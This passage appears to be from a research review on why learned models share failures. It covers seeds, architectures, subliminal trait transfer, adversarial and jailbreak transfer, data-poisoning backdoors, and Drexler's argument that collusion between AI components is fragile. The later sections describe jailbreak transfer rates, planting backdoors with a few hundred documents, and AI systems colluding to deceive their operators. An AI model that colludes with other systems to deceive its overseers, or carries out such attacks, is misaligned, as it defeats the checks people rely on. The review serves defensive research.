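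To find out whether this score predicts shared mistakes, Tieman and Markou tested the same models on ten benchmarks. After controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning, they found that pairs with higher scores gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten. The average rank correlation was −0.22, so the score accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. When they used two stronger embedding models to control for meaning, the correlation was only −0.13 and −0.11. The correlation was stronger, between −0.25 and −0.34, in analyses that removed each model's general tendencies, leaving only what was particular to each pair.

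The result also depends on the compressor, since the association was weaker with gzip and bzip2, common programs that capture less of the order in a text. Differences in meaning alone had almost no association with shared mistakes (correlation −0.02). The similarity that Jiang and colleagues observed in open-ended answers therefore does not reliably indicate that models will make the same factual mistakes.

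The researchers then ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by diversity and compared the top 200 with groups of similar accuracy. Under majority vote, the more diverse groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than the others (11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7). They also gave slightly more correct answers (72.4, compared with 71.6). On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority.

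This is a useful improvement for a method that needs no answer key, but it depends on the voting rule. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups gave fewer answers, and those answers were right no more often than the answers of comparable groups.

### Causes and uses that benchmarks leave out

Surveys compare existing models, so they cannot show what would happen if a developer changed one thing. Two models from the same company may share training data, training methods, engineers and earlier models, and Kim and colleagues' comparison cannot separate these influences. The characteristics they recorded explain between a third and two-thirds of the variation in how closely models' errors matched. Goel and colleagues also make no causal claim about judges or training. They note that a causal test would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which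 nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

Most models in the two 2025 leaderboard studies are also far less capable than current ones. Tieman and Markou included newer models, such as GPT-5.6, and found that the strongest made too few mistakes on several benchmarks for a precise comparison. As accuracy rises, researchers need either much harder questions or many more of them, and errors in the answer key account for a larger share of apparent mistakes.

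A benchmark score may overstate how well models do at related work. In the Colombian study, models also wrote answers to 737 legal questions, and two judge models compared these answers with ones written by experts. No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, although the best had answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, so multiple-choice questions can help a designer choose a model but not estimate how often it will fail in practice.

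In one task that resembles a real use, Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants would receive no interview. When the employers used different language models, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the shared rejections were mistakes. In a separate simulation where each employer could hire one person, the newest models chose better applicants than a random mix of models did, even though the newest models' ratings were more alike.

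## Training experiments: which differences make models fail differently

Surveys of released models cannot separate the causes of shared mistakes, so researchers also train models that differ in a known way and compare their mistakes.

### Random seeds

A neural network starts training with random parameters, also called weights, and sees the training examples in a random order. A random seed determines both. A developer can build an ensemble by repeating the same training run with a different seed for each member, which requires no new data or design.

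Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks trained from different seeds with variants of a single run, such as copies saved at different stages of training. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the networks from different seeds disagreed less than independent networks would, but more than similarly accurate variants of one run. Fort and colleagues' explanation is that training can end at many separate solutions that fit the data about equally well, while variants of one run stay close to the solution it reached.

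The difference also appeared on unfamiliar images. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then tested them on photos of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. On a measure that is zero when predictions are identical, networks from different seeds scored 0.384 and copies from one run scored 0.153. A system can therefore use disagreement between seeds as a sign that an input is unlike anything in its training data.

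Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training examples produces different networks. Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights mattered more, while *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a larger benefit from changing the order for language models with 300 million parameters. Each extra network in an ensemble takes as much training as the first. Ensembles of five are common, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), and larger ones bring diminishing returns.

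Members of a seed ensemble learn from the same data, so they also learn many of the same mistakes. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of the error an ensemble can remove. They used loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. Let L be the members' average loss, L_ens the loss of their combined prediction, and E the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. Then

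L − E = (L − L_ens) + (L_ens − E).

The first term on the right is the loss that combining the members removes, and it is larger when they disagree more. The second is the loss that remains, including errors that all the members share. For models trained on C4, a web dataset, the fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the first term by about 31% and the second by about 42%. Because the first term shrinks more slowly, combining models would remove a growing share of the avoidable loss as models grow.

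This is more encouraging than the leaderboard surveys, in which accurate models shared more of their mistakes. But loss depends on the probabilities that a model assigns to text, and a model can lower its loss without failing less often at a task. The size of the remaining error is also uncertain, because nobody knows E exactly.

### Architecture and training objective

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) tested 82 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, and compared most of them with ResNet-50, a standard network. The main comparison included only models that classified 74% to 78% of the photos correctly, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the results.

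Their measure, d, is the share of photos that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. If the models' error rates are e₁ and e₂, both fail on (e₁ + e₂ − d)/2 of the photos. If failures were independent, each pair in the table would fail together on only 5% to 6% of photos.

| Model paired with ResNet-50 | Main difference | Only one is right | Both fail | Accuracy when combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
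| Another ResNet-50 | Seed | 8.5% | 19% | 77.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 14.7% | 17% | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 18% | 78.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | Architecture and more labelled images | 12.5% | 17% | 79.7% |
| ALIGN | Objective, data and architecture | 23.0% | 13% | 83.4% |

Two ResNet-50s trained from different random seeds failed together about 3.5 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Changing the architecture or the training objective reduced this overlap only a little. ALIGN differed much more, but it and ResNet-50 still failed together about twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

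ALIGN learned by matching images from the web with the text around them, while ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet's labelled photos. The two models differed in both data and objective, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. More data alone may not be enough to make models fail differently, since ViT-S/16 learned from a larger set of labelled images and still failed together with ResNet-50 about as often as ViT-B/16 did.

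Shared labels may also make models' failures more correlated. When the researchers gave ALIGN a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 84.7%. The share of photos that both ALIGN and ResNet-50 got wrong fell to 11%, but it rose from about two to about three times the share expected if their failures were independent.

Models trained in very different ways were also good at different things. CLIP, which like ALIGN learned from images and text, did better on man-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on nature. Different inputs were therefore difficult for each, as Littlewood and Miller's model requires. Such differences can make weak models useful. Adding only models with an accuracy of at most 77.4% to one with 82.9% raised the combined accuracy to 86.7%. The researchers chose the additions by how much each raised accuracy, so the result may look better than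 it would on new photos.

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, took their motivation directly from Littlewood and Miller. They expected that different images would be hard for models with different designs, including photos spoiled by lines, water drops or other obstructions. Architecture did make a large difference to how much accuracy single models lost. Adding lines to the photos reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 35%, and that of a vision transformer, a different type of network, from 81% to 61%.

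They then formed all 364 possible groups of three from 14 models and compared each group with its best member. When the models voted, most groups did worse than their best member. Averaging the models' scores before choosing an answer worked better, because a model with high confidence can then outweigh two with low confidence.

Groups whose members disagreed more tended to gain less, partly because inaccurate models make more mistakes and so disagree more. The researchers therefore tried another measure of diversity, based on which pixels influenced each model's decision. Groups that were more diverse by this measure tended to gain more, but on the spoiled photos the members' average accuracy predicted the gain better. Neither measure estimates the difficulty functions in Littlewood and Miller's model.

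Small design changes helped little. Rosales and colleagues derived 11 networks from one larger network by varying their depth and width, and no group of three gained more than about 0.04%. Training three ResNet-50s with a penalty for making similar predictions did not make the group more robust either. But a training method that balanced the group's accuracy with each member's improved results on three of the four kinds of corrupted photo.

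Architecture may matter even less for language models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares transformers, the design behind most language models, with two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. The models were trained on the same web text, with six seeds for each architecture. After only 80 of the 4,000 training steps, any two models' word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93. Some words are easy for any model to predict, which raises the correlation, and the study did not measure mistakes on tasks. But it gives little reason to expect a new architecture to remove errors learned from shared text.

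### Pretraining data and fine-tuning

Few experiments change a language model's pretraining data, the large body of text it first learns from, while keeping everything else fixed. Each new dataset requires a complete pretraining run, and the computation needed is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of text. A model 100 times larger that learns from 100 times as much text takes about 10,000 times as much computation to train. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, called such an experiment "costly and unrealistic" for their purposes.

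*DataDecide* (2025) made a small-scale version possible by releasing models trained on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes up to a billion parameters and with three random seeds. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gave the billion-parameter models the same safety training, then tested each on 3,212 harmful requests written to get past that training and measured how often it failed to refuse.

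| What two models share | Correlation between their failure rates on each request |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor seed | 0.779 |

Changing the data as well as the seed made little further difference to which requests a model failed on. On the tenth of requests where one model failed most often, a model with another seed failed 93% as often as the first, and a model that also had different data failed 92% as often. The data had more influence on how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

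A model's failure rate on each request works like a difficulty function, so a correlation of 0.779 is the kind of positive covariance that Littlewood and colleagues expected. But the datasets can overlap, because some of their differences come from filtering and mixing. The models were also small and had the same architecture and safety training. Different data might help more with factual mistakes, since a falsehood may appear in one dataset but not another.

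Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, takes much less compute than pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues tested how much it changes a model's cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds. They scored the fine-tuned models on 32 biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate.

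Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. This was true when the base models were OLMo and T5, and also when they were Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so pretraining data may not be the only reason their biases differ. Two models that share a bias are more likely to err in the same direction, though they may not fail on the same questions.

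Other experiments also suggest that models must separate early in training to become very different. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the longer language models shared a training run before splitting off, the less they disagreed. Two products fine-tuned from the same base model are therefore likely to share many weaknesses.

### Different inputs for the same task

Learned models can also have functional diversity. In a car, one model might interpret camera images and another radar signals, so darkness would affect the first much more than the second. Rosales and colleagues mention combining cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, but they did not test this. Using separate sensors removes some common causes of failure, but two models can still make the same mistake if both learned from the same incorrect labels.

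Input diversification requires fewer resources. It gives each model a different version of the same input, such as a photo with added noise or a rotated photo. In the talk *High-Availability Machine Learning Systems*, Machida (2025) explains that a small change to an image can cause a model to misclassify it, so such a change can also correct a wrong classification. Even a single model can provide two answers to compare, one for the original input and one for the altered version.

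Suppose model A fails on an original image with probability P. Let α be the probability that model B fails on an image that A gets wrong, and β the probability that A also fails on the altered copy after failing on the original. The system gives an answer only when its two results agree. If two wrong results always agree, which is the worst case, the probability of a wrong answer is

- αP for two models that see the same image,
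- βP for one model that sees both images, and
- [βα₁ + (1 − β)α₂]P if A sees the original and B sees the copy.

Here α₁ is the probability that B fails on the copy when A would fail on both images, and α₂ is the probability that B fails on the copy when A would fail only on the original. If P is 10%, α is 0.3 and β is 0.4, two models that see the same image give wrong answers on 3% of inputs, and one model that sees both images gives them on 4%. If α₁ is 0.3 and α₂ is 0.05, giving the original to A and the copy to B lowers the rate to 1.5%. The benefit disappears if the alteration makes the copy much harder for B.

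Machida tested two networks, LeNet and AlexNet, on handwritten digits, using two inputs, an original and a noisy copy. The six possible two-version designs avoided wrong answers on 99.16% to 99.67% of inputs. The three best designs were practically tied, so the extra diversity in some designs brought no visible benefit on this easy task. Machida still expects using two models and two inputs to be preferable in most practical cases.

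In 2023, Qiang Wen and colleagues used both kinds of diversity in a system for recognizing traffic signs. The system used three neural networks and three forms of input, and Machida presents it as more reliable than a single-version system. That comparison does not show whether the different networks or the different inputs mattered more, because both varied.

Machida also describes tests in a driving simulator with three sizes of the object detector YOLOv5. Researchers damaged some detectors by randomly changing their parameters, which made them miss vehicles. The three-version system tolerated one damaged detector, but damage to more of them could make it unsafe. When the system periodically replaced its detectors with undamaged copies, it had no collisions on any tested route. The tests don't show how often three undamaged detectors miss the same pedestrian.

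### Learned models and other methods

Replacing one learned model with hand-written rules, as in Littlewood and Rushby's simple safety channel, would remove training data as a shared cause of failure. Few studies have directly measured how often a learned component and a rule-based one fail together, but there are some comparisons between different learning methods.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares several methods trained on the same data. On tables of numbers, every pair of methods had positively correlated errors. The correlation was especially high between random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees.

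*Ace-CEFR* (2025) studies models that rate how difficult a text is for language learners. A linear model had no information about meaning and the language model BERT had none about word length, so they made different kinds of mistakes. Combining BERT with a larger language model reduced the average squared error from 0.36 to 0.33 on 355 texts. Adding the linear model brought no clear further improvement because, despite its different mistakes, it did not have enough useful information to correct the other models.

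### How traits pass from one model to another

Models can also become similar because one learned from another. In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, and the student can copy the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' data contain a possible example. ViT-B/16 and DeiT-Tiny are both vision transformers with an accuracy of about 74.5%, but only DeiT-Tiny was trained through distillation. On 12.5% of photos, exactly one of DeiT-Tiny and ResNet-50 was right, compared with 14.7% for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. DeiT-Tiny may have become more like ResNet-50 by imitating a teacher that resembled it, but the two transformers also differ in size, which could explain the gap.

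Traits can even pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love an animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before fine-tuning.

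Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between models with independently chosen starting weights. Their mathematical explanation is that if both models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs can move its weights in the same direction the teacher's moved. This brings the student closer to the teacher in other ways too.

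Later experiments show that a shared starting point helps but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied starting weights, data order, dataset, size and architecture in small models. They compared each student with control students that had learned from numbers without the trait.

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median increase among those students |
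|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and datasets | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was therefore much weaker between different models when students learned from lists of numbers. But many developers let the student write text and train it to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage.

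Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% with no instructions. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in a small Pythia model even when they trained all its weights, so LoRA is not always necessary.

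*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more detailed explanation. In its experiments, the trait corresponded to one direction in the values that a model computes internally. Pushing the original model's computed values in that direction produced the trait, and removing the direction eliminated nearly all the effect.

Traits can also reach components that designers might consider separate. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers, scored by a judge model, and still acquired the judge's hidden trait. If a system uses the same judge for training and for choosing answers, that judge could therefore share biases with the system's components.

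Using different types of output does not prevent transfer either. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on a teacher's number sequences, then used it to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the teacher's favourite animal more often than when the original model interpreted the prompts. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait through a line of models, each of which learned from the one before, and reports that the trait decays slowly.

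Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, and they do not measure whether teacher and student then fail on the same inputs. But they show that filtering the text may not remove a common cause, whether accidental or from deliberately poisoned data. A designer who wants diverse models therefore needs to know which company made each model and which other models supplied its training data and feedback.

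### Which common causes each difference removes

| Difference | Common causes it can reduce | Common causes that remain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Data, labels, objective and architecture | Strong evidence of differences, but many failures still coincide |
| Architecture | Weaknesses of one design | Data, labels and objective | Moderate for images, weak and indirect for language |
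| Fine-tuning | Habits learned from one fine-tuning dataset | Most of what the base model learned | Moderate, mostly from small models and indirect measures |
| Training objective | Habits encouraged by one objective | Shared data and labels | Moderate for images, but researchers often changed the data too |
| Pretraining data | Errors present in only one dataset | Errors in both datasets, architecture and shared fine-tuning | Weak for language, with one small-model study of safety failures |
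| Altered copies of an input | Sensitivity to small details of an image | Anything missing from the original and errors in shared training data | Limited tests on digits and traffic signs |
| Type of sensor | Conditions that defeat one sensor | Shared labels and mistaken requirements | Plausible, with little direct measurement |
| Learned or rule-based method | Errors from training data | Mistaken requirements and faulty shared inputs | Plausible, with little direct measurement |
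| Separate teachers and judges | Traits inherited from one model | Overlap in the original training data | Strong evidence that traits can pass, but little on coincident failures |

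## Deliberate failure: attackers, poisoned data and cooperating components

Most of the failure rates in the earlier experiments come from inputs that nobody designed to cause failures. Attackers design inputs to cause failures, and components that can coordinate might deliberately fail together. Versions that rarely fail together in tests may therefore do so much more often in use.

### Why ordinary failure rates stop applying

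Eckhardt and Lee's model weights each input by how often it occurs in use, and an attacker can change those frequencies. Suppose that, with ordinary users, two versions each fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs and both fail on 1 in a million. An attacker who finds an input that defeats both versions can send it repeatedly, and the system will fail every time. Its security then depends on whether any such input exists and how much work it takes to find one.

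Knight and Leveson's data contain inputs of this kind. Two inputs each caused eight student programs to fail. They barely affect any measured failure rate, but whenever someone sent one of them, a vote among any three of the eight programs it affects would fail.

Littlewood and Rushby's pairing of a complex channel with a simple one keeps part of its guarantee under attack. In their example, the limit on the system's failure probability is 1 in 100,000, leaving aside common causes. If an attacker can defeat the complex channel at will, the limit rises to 1 in 100, which is the chance that the simple channel contains a fault for the attacker to exploit.

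### Adversarial examples and transfer

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an input that a model misclassifies even though it closely resembles one that the model classifies correctly. With images, the difference between the two can be too small for a person to notice.

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that the attacker did not use to make it. *TRS* (2021), which studies ensembles of image classifiers, counts a transfer only if both models classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. A transfer is therefore a coincident failure that someone has caused on purpose. Because examples can transfer, attackers can use a model of their own to prepare an attack on a system they cannot inspect.

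*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes the transfer of attacks between networks to patterns in images that help predict the label but mean nothing to people. Networks trained separately on the same images tend to rely on the same patterns, so a change that disturbs one network often disturbs the others.

### Combining weak defences

By 2017, researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, but none was strong. Warren He and colleagues asked whether combining several weak defences would make a strong one. They assumed that the attacker knows the whole system, including its defences, and looks for one image that defeats all of it.

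The first system they tested, feature squeezing, is a form of input diversification. It gives a classifier the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the three predictions differ too much. Its developers had reported that it correctly sorted 99.74% of a mixed set of ordinary and altered images, but the attacks in that test took no account of the defence. Attacks by He and colleagues defeated it on every image they tried. Compared with defeating colour reduction alone, this required 23% larger changes to images of handwritten digits, but smaller changes to the small photos of CIFAR-10.

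The second system combined a general classifier with specialists, each trained on only some of the classes, and treated disagreement as a warning. Images produced by He and colleagues made the general classifier and all the relevant specialists agree on the same wrong label. These images needed 81% more distortion than images that fooled a single classifier.

The third combined three detectors from different research teams and rejected an image if any of them objected. The distortion needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three. Distortion here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's brightness values, which range from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so a distortion of 0.18 means a typical change of about 0.003 per value, less than one of the 255 steps between the darkest and the brightest.

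The detectors added so little partly because attacks transferred between them. Images made to evade one detector also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair and the direction. In one pair, images made against the first detector evaded the second 92% of the time, while images made against the second evaded the first only 18% of the time. The second detector adds little in such a pair, because an attacker who defeats the first has usually defeated both.

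### Training models to have different weaknesses

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the overlap during training. Their method creates images that expose the patterns each network relies on, then trains the other networks to classify those images correctly. In an ensemble of three small networks trained on CIFAR-10, only 3% to 6% of the successful attacks on one network also fooled another. With an earlier method for diversifying ensembles, 60% to 70% did, and with a second, more than 80% did between two of the three networks.

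The ensemble resisted attacks prepared on other models much better than earlier ensembles did. However, Yang and colleagues call its robustness against attackers with full access to it "still quite low", because their method makes the networks' weaknesses differ without removing them.

A simplified calculation shows why different weaknesses offer limited protection. A model's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input increases its error fastest. Suppose N models respond linearly to changes in the input, their gradients are all at right angles, and fooling any one of them takes a distortion of size d. An attacker can fool all N by adding the N changes together, because changes at right angles don't interfere with each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the combined distortion has size d√N. Fooling all three members of an ensemble therefore takes 1.7 times the distortion needed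 for one, and fooling two of the three, which is enough to win a vote, takes 1.4 times. Making the required distortion ten times larger would take 100 such models, even if the attacker had to fool every one.

Real networks respond less regularly, so gradients at right angles may not even prevent transfer. A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input, and in some networks it changes sharply within a short distance. *TRS* limits this change with a number β, which is small for a smooth model. If ℓ is the loss, g the gradient and δ the change to the input, then

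ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½β‖δ‖².

Suppose the attacker follows one model's gradient and the other model's gradient is at right angles to it. The term g·δ is then zero for the second model, so its loss can rise by at most ½β‖δ‖². For a change of length 0.5, this limit is 0.125 if β is 1, which would seldom change the answer. If β is 40, the limit is 5, enough to reduce the probability of the correct label from nearly 100% to below 1%. *TRS* illustrates the problem with two zigzag boundaries between classes, which can be at right angles almost everywhere and still run so close together that the same change crosses both.

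*TRS* therefore trains networks to be smooth as well as to have different gradients. The table compares ensembles under the same attack, in which the attacker has full access but can change each brightness value by only a limited amount.

| Altered images still classified correctly | Digits, changes up to 10% | CIFAR-10, changes up to 1% | CIFAR-10, changes up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different gradients only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
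| Method of Yang and colleagues | 69.2% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Different gradients and smoothness, from *TRS* | 93.0% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Smoothness makes a large difference, partly because it makes each network harder to fool, which would help even without diversity. The protection also depends on the attack. Against a different attack at its strongest setting, the smooth ensemble classified only 1.4% of digits correctly.

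### Transfer between language models

Attacks on language models include jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, which place instructions in material the model processes for a user, such as an email. The largest collections of such attacks come from public competitions.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and caused more than 60,000 violations of the models' rules. The organisers then tested attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. One reusable attack succeeded in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three of Google's models, and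 in 33% on one model each from Cohere and Meta. The paper warns that different AI systems could fail together.

The pattern among robust and weak models reduces the benefit of redundancy. If a system fails only when every version fails, its probability of failure is the probability that an attack defeats the most robust version, multiplied by the probability that the same attack then defeats all the others. If attacks that defeat the most robust version nearly always defeat the rest, the second probability is close to 1, and the weaker versions add almost no protection.

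*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 13 models and 41 scenarios. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at the lower rate, and a 59% chance in ten attempts at the higher rate.

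Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. But the organisers also published 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model that did not work on any of the closed models, so the models do not share every weakness. Neither result shows how often attacks typically transfer. The organisers chose to publish the 95 attacks because they did not transfer. Participants could also adapt a strategy that had worked on one model to attack another, which may make weaknesses look more widely shared than they are.

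Controlled tests give more direct measurements. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) developed an automated attack against one model at a time, then tried it on other models.

| Model used to develop the attack | Model tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b | 43% |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b | 84% |
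| gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4.1-mini | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | 75% |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o | 71% |

The last four models in the table all come from OpenAI. Replacing one with another would have given little protection, even though they differ in size and only some are openly available. Switching to another company's model helped more in the Qwen tests, but the attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time.

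A high transfer rate does not prove that two models share a weakness. If 45% of all attacks of this strength succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, regardless of which model they were developed on, a transfer rate of 45% would be consistent with independent failures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, found several attacks that succeeded more often on other models than on the one used to develop them. This can happen only if success depends partly on how weak the target is. The attack that transferred best in the survey succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average.

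When attacks succeed this often, combining two models would not help much even if they failed independently. The attack developed on Qwen2.5-7B worked on that model for 88% of harmful requests and on Llama-3.1-8B for 45%. If both tests used the same requests, the attack must have worked on both models for at least 33% of them. That figure would be 40% if the failures were independent and 45% if they overlapped completely. A designer would gain far more by making either model harder to attack than by finding two models whose failures overlap less.

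Closed models have sometimes resisted transferred attacks better than open ones. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on an open Qwen model succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 21% of the time, much less often than on several open models from other families. But companies can put filters around closed models, which may explain part of the difference.

Designers might hope to predict transfer without running attacks. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models from three families using 10,000 harmless requests. For each request, they found the 100 others with the most similar internal representations in each model. They counted two models as similar if these lists overlapped. They then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other.

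No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs still showed strong transfer. A designer could therefore use such a test as a reason to avoid a pair of models, but not as evidence that a pair is safe. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, similarity predicted transfer more closely.

### Poisoned data as a common cause

An attacker can also act before training, by placing documents where developers will collect them. The attacker may be trying to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase in the input. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

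In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the success of a poisoning attack depended more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a harmless backdoor that made a model produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text.

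If several developers collect text from the same web pages, the same few hundred poisoned documents could plant the same backdoor in all their models. This is an inference, since the experiment did not test models from separate developers. If the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depends on a model's size, combining large and small models would not prevent a shared backdoor. Using different random seeds would not help either, because every model would still learn from the poisoned documents.

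Ordinary tests would probably miss the problem, because the difficulty function would be close to 1 on inputs that contain the phrase and unchanged on all others. An assessor could run the 46,000 failure-free tests needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 without ever using the phrase. The attacker, who knows the phrase, could then make all the versions fail at once.

Differences in training data offer some protection. A version that was not trained on the poisoned documents would answer normally when the others did not, and a system that stops on disagreement would halt. Filters could create such a difference even if developers start with the same pages. If an attacker places 400 documents, a filter that removes 30% would leave 280, which is probably enough to plant the backdoor, while one that removes 80% would leave 80, which is probably too few. If two developers use similar filters,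 however, both of their models may be affected. A model not trained on the documents could still acquire unwanted traits from a teacher model through subliminal learning.

The experiment does not fully show how dangerous poisoning is. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated backdoors may require more poisoned documents. Today's largest models also have far more than 13 billion parameters, and later training might weaken a backdoor.

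### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

Some AI safety researchers also worry that very capable components could work together to deceive their operators, even without an attacker or poisoned data. If one system gave a dishonest answer and its checkers supported it, adding more checkers would not help. Tests might not reveal this, because the systems could behave well until deception was more likely to succeed.

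Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that designers can prevent such collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. The argument concerns systems that answer questions and assumes that designers control what information each system receives. Drexler also lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and a later version, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds communication to the list.

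| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | How designers could arrange this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few systems | Many systems | Have several systems propose answers |
| Defectors | Plans that work if only some systems join | Plans that fail unless all join | Use many critics, any of which can expose a deception |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposing objectives | Make proposers and critics compete |
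| Communication | Free contact between all systems | Few, limited channels | Connect systems only where the task requires it |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can hardly observe | Use fixed models that keep no memory between problems |
| Knowledge | Shared knowledge of the whole arrangement | Little shared knowledge of it | Give each system only the information for its task |

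Whether adding critics makes collusion harder depends on how much power the system gives a critic that refuses to collude. If nine critics decide by majority vote, five can collude to approve a dishonest answer, whereas all nine must collude if any one of them can veto it. Without a veto, a larger group may even make collusion easier, because it offers more possible partners. But a veto also lets one mistaken or dishonest critic block a good answer.

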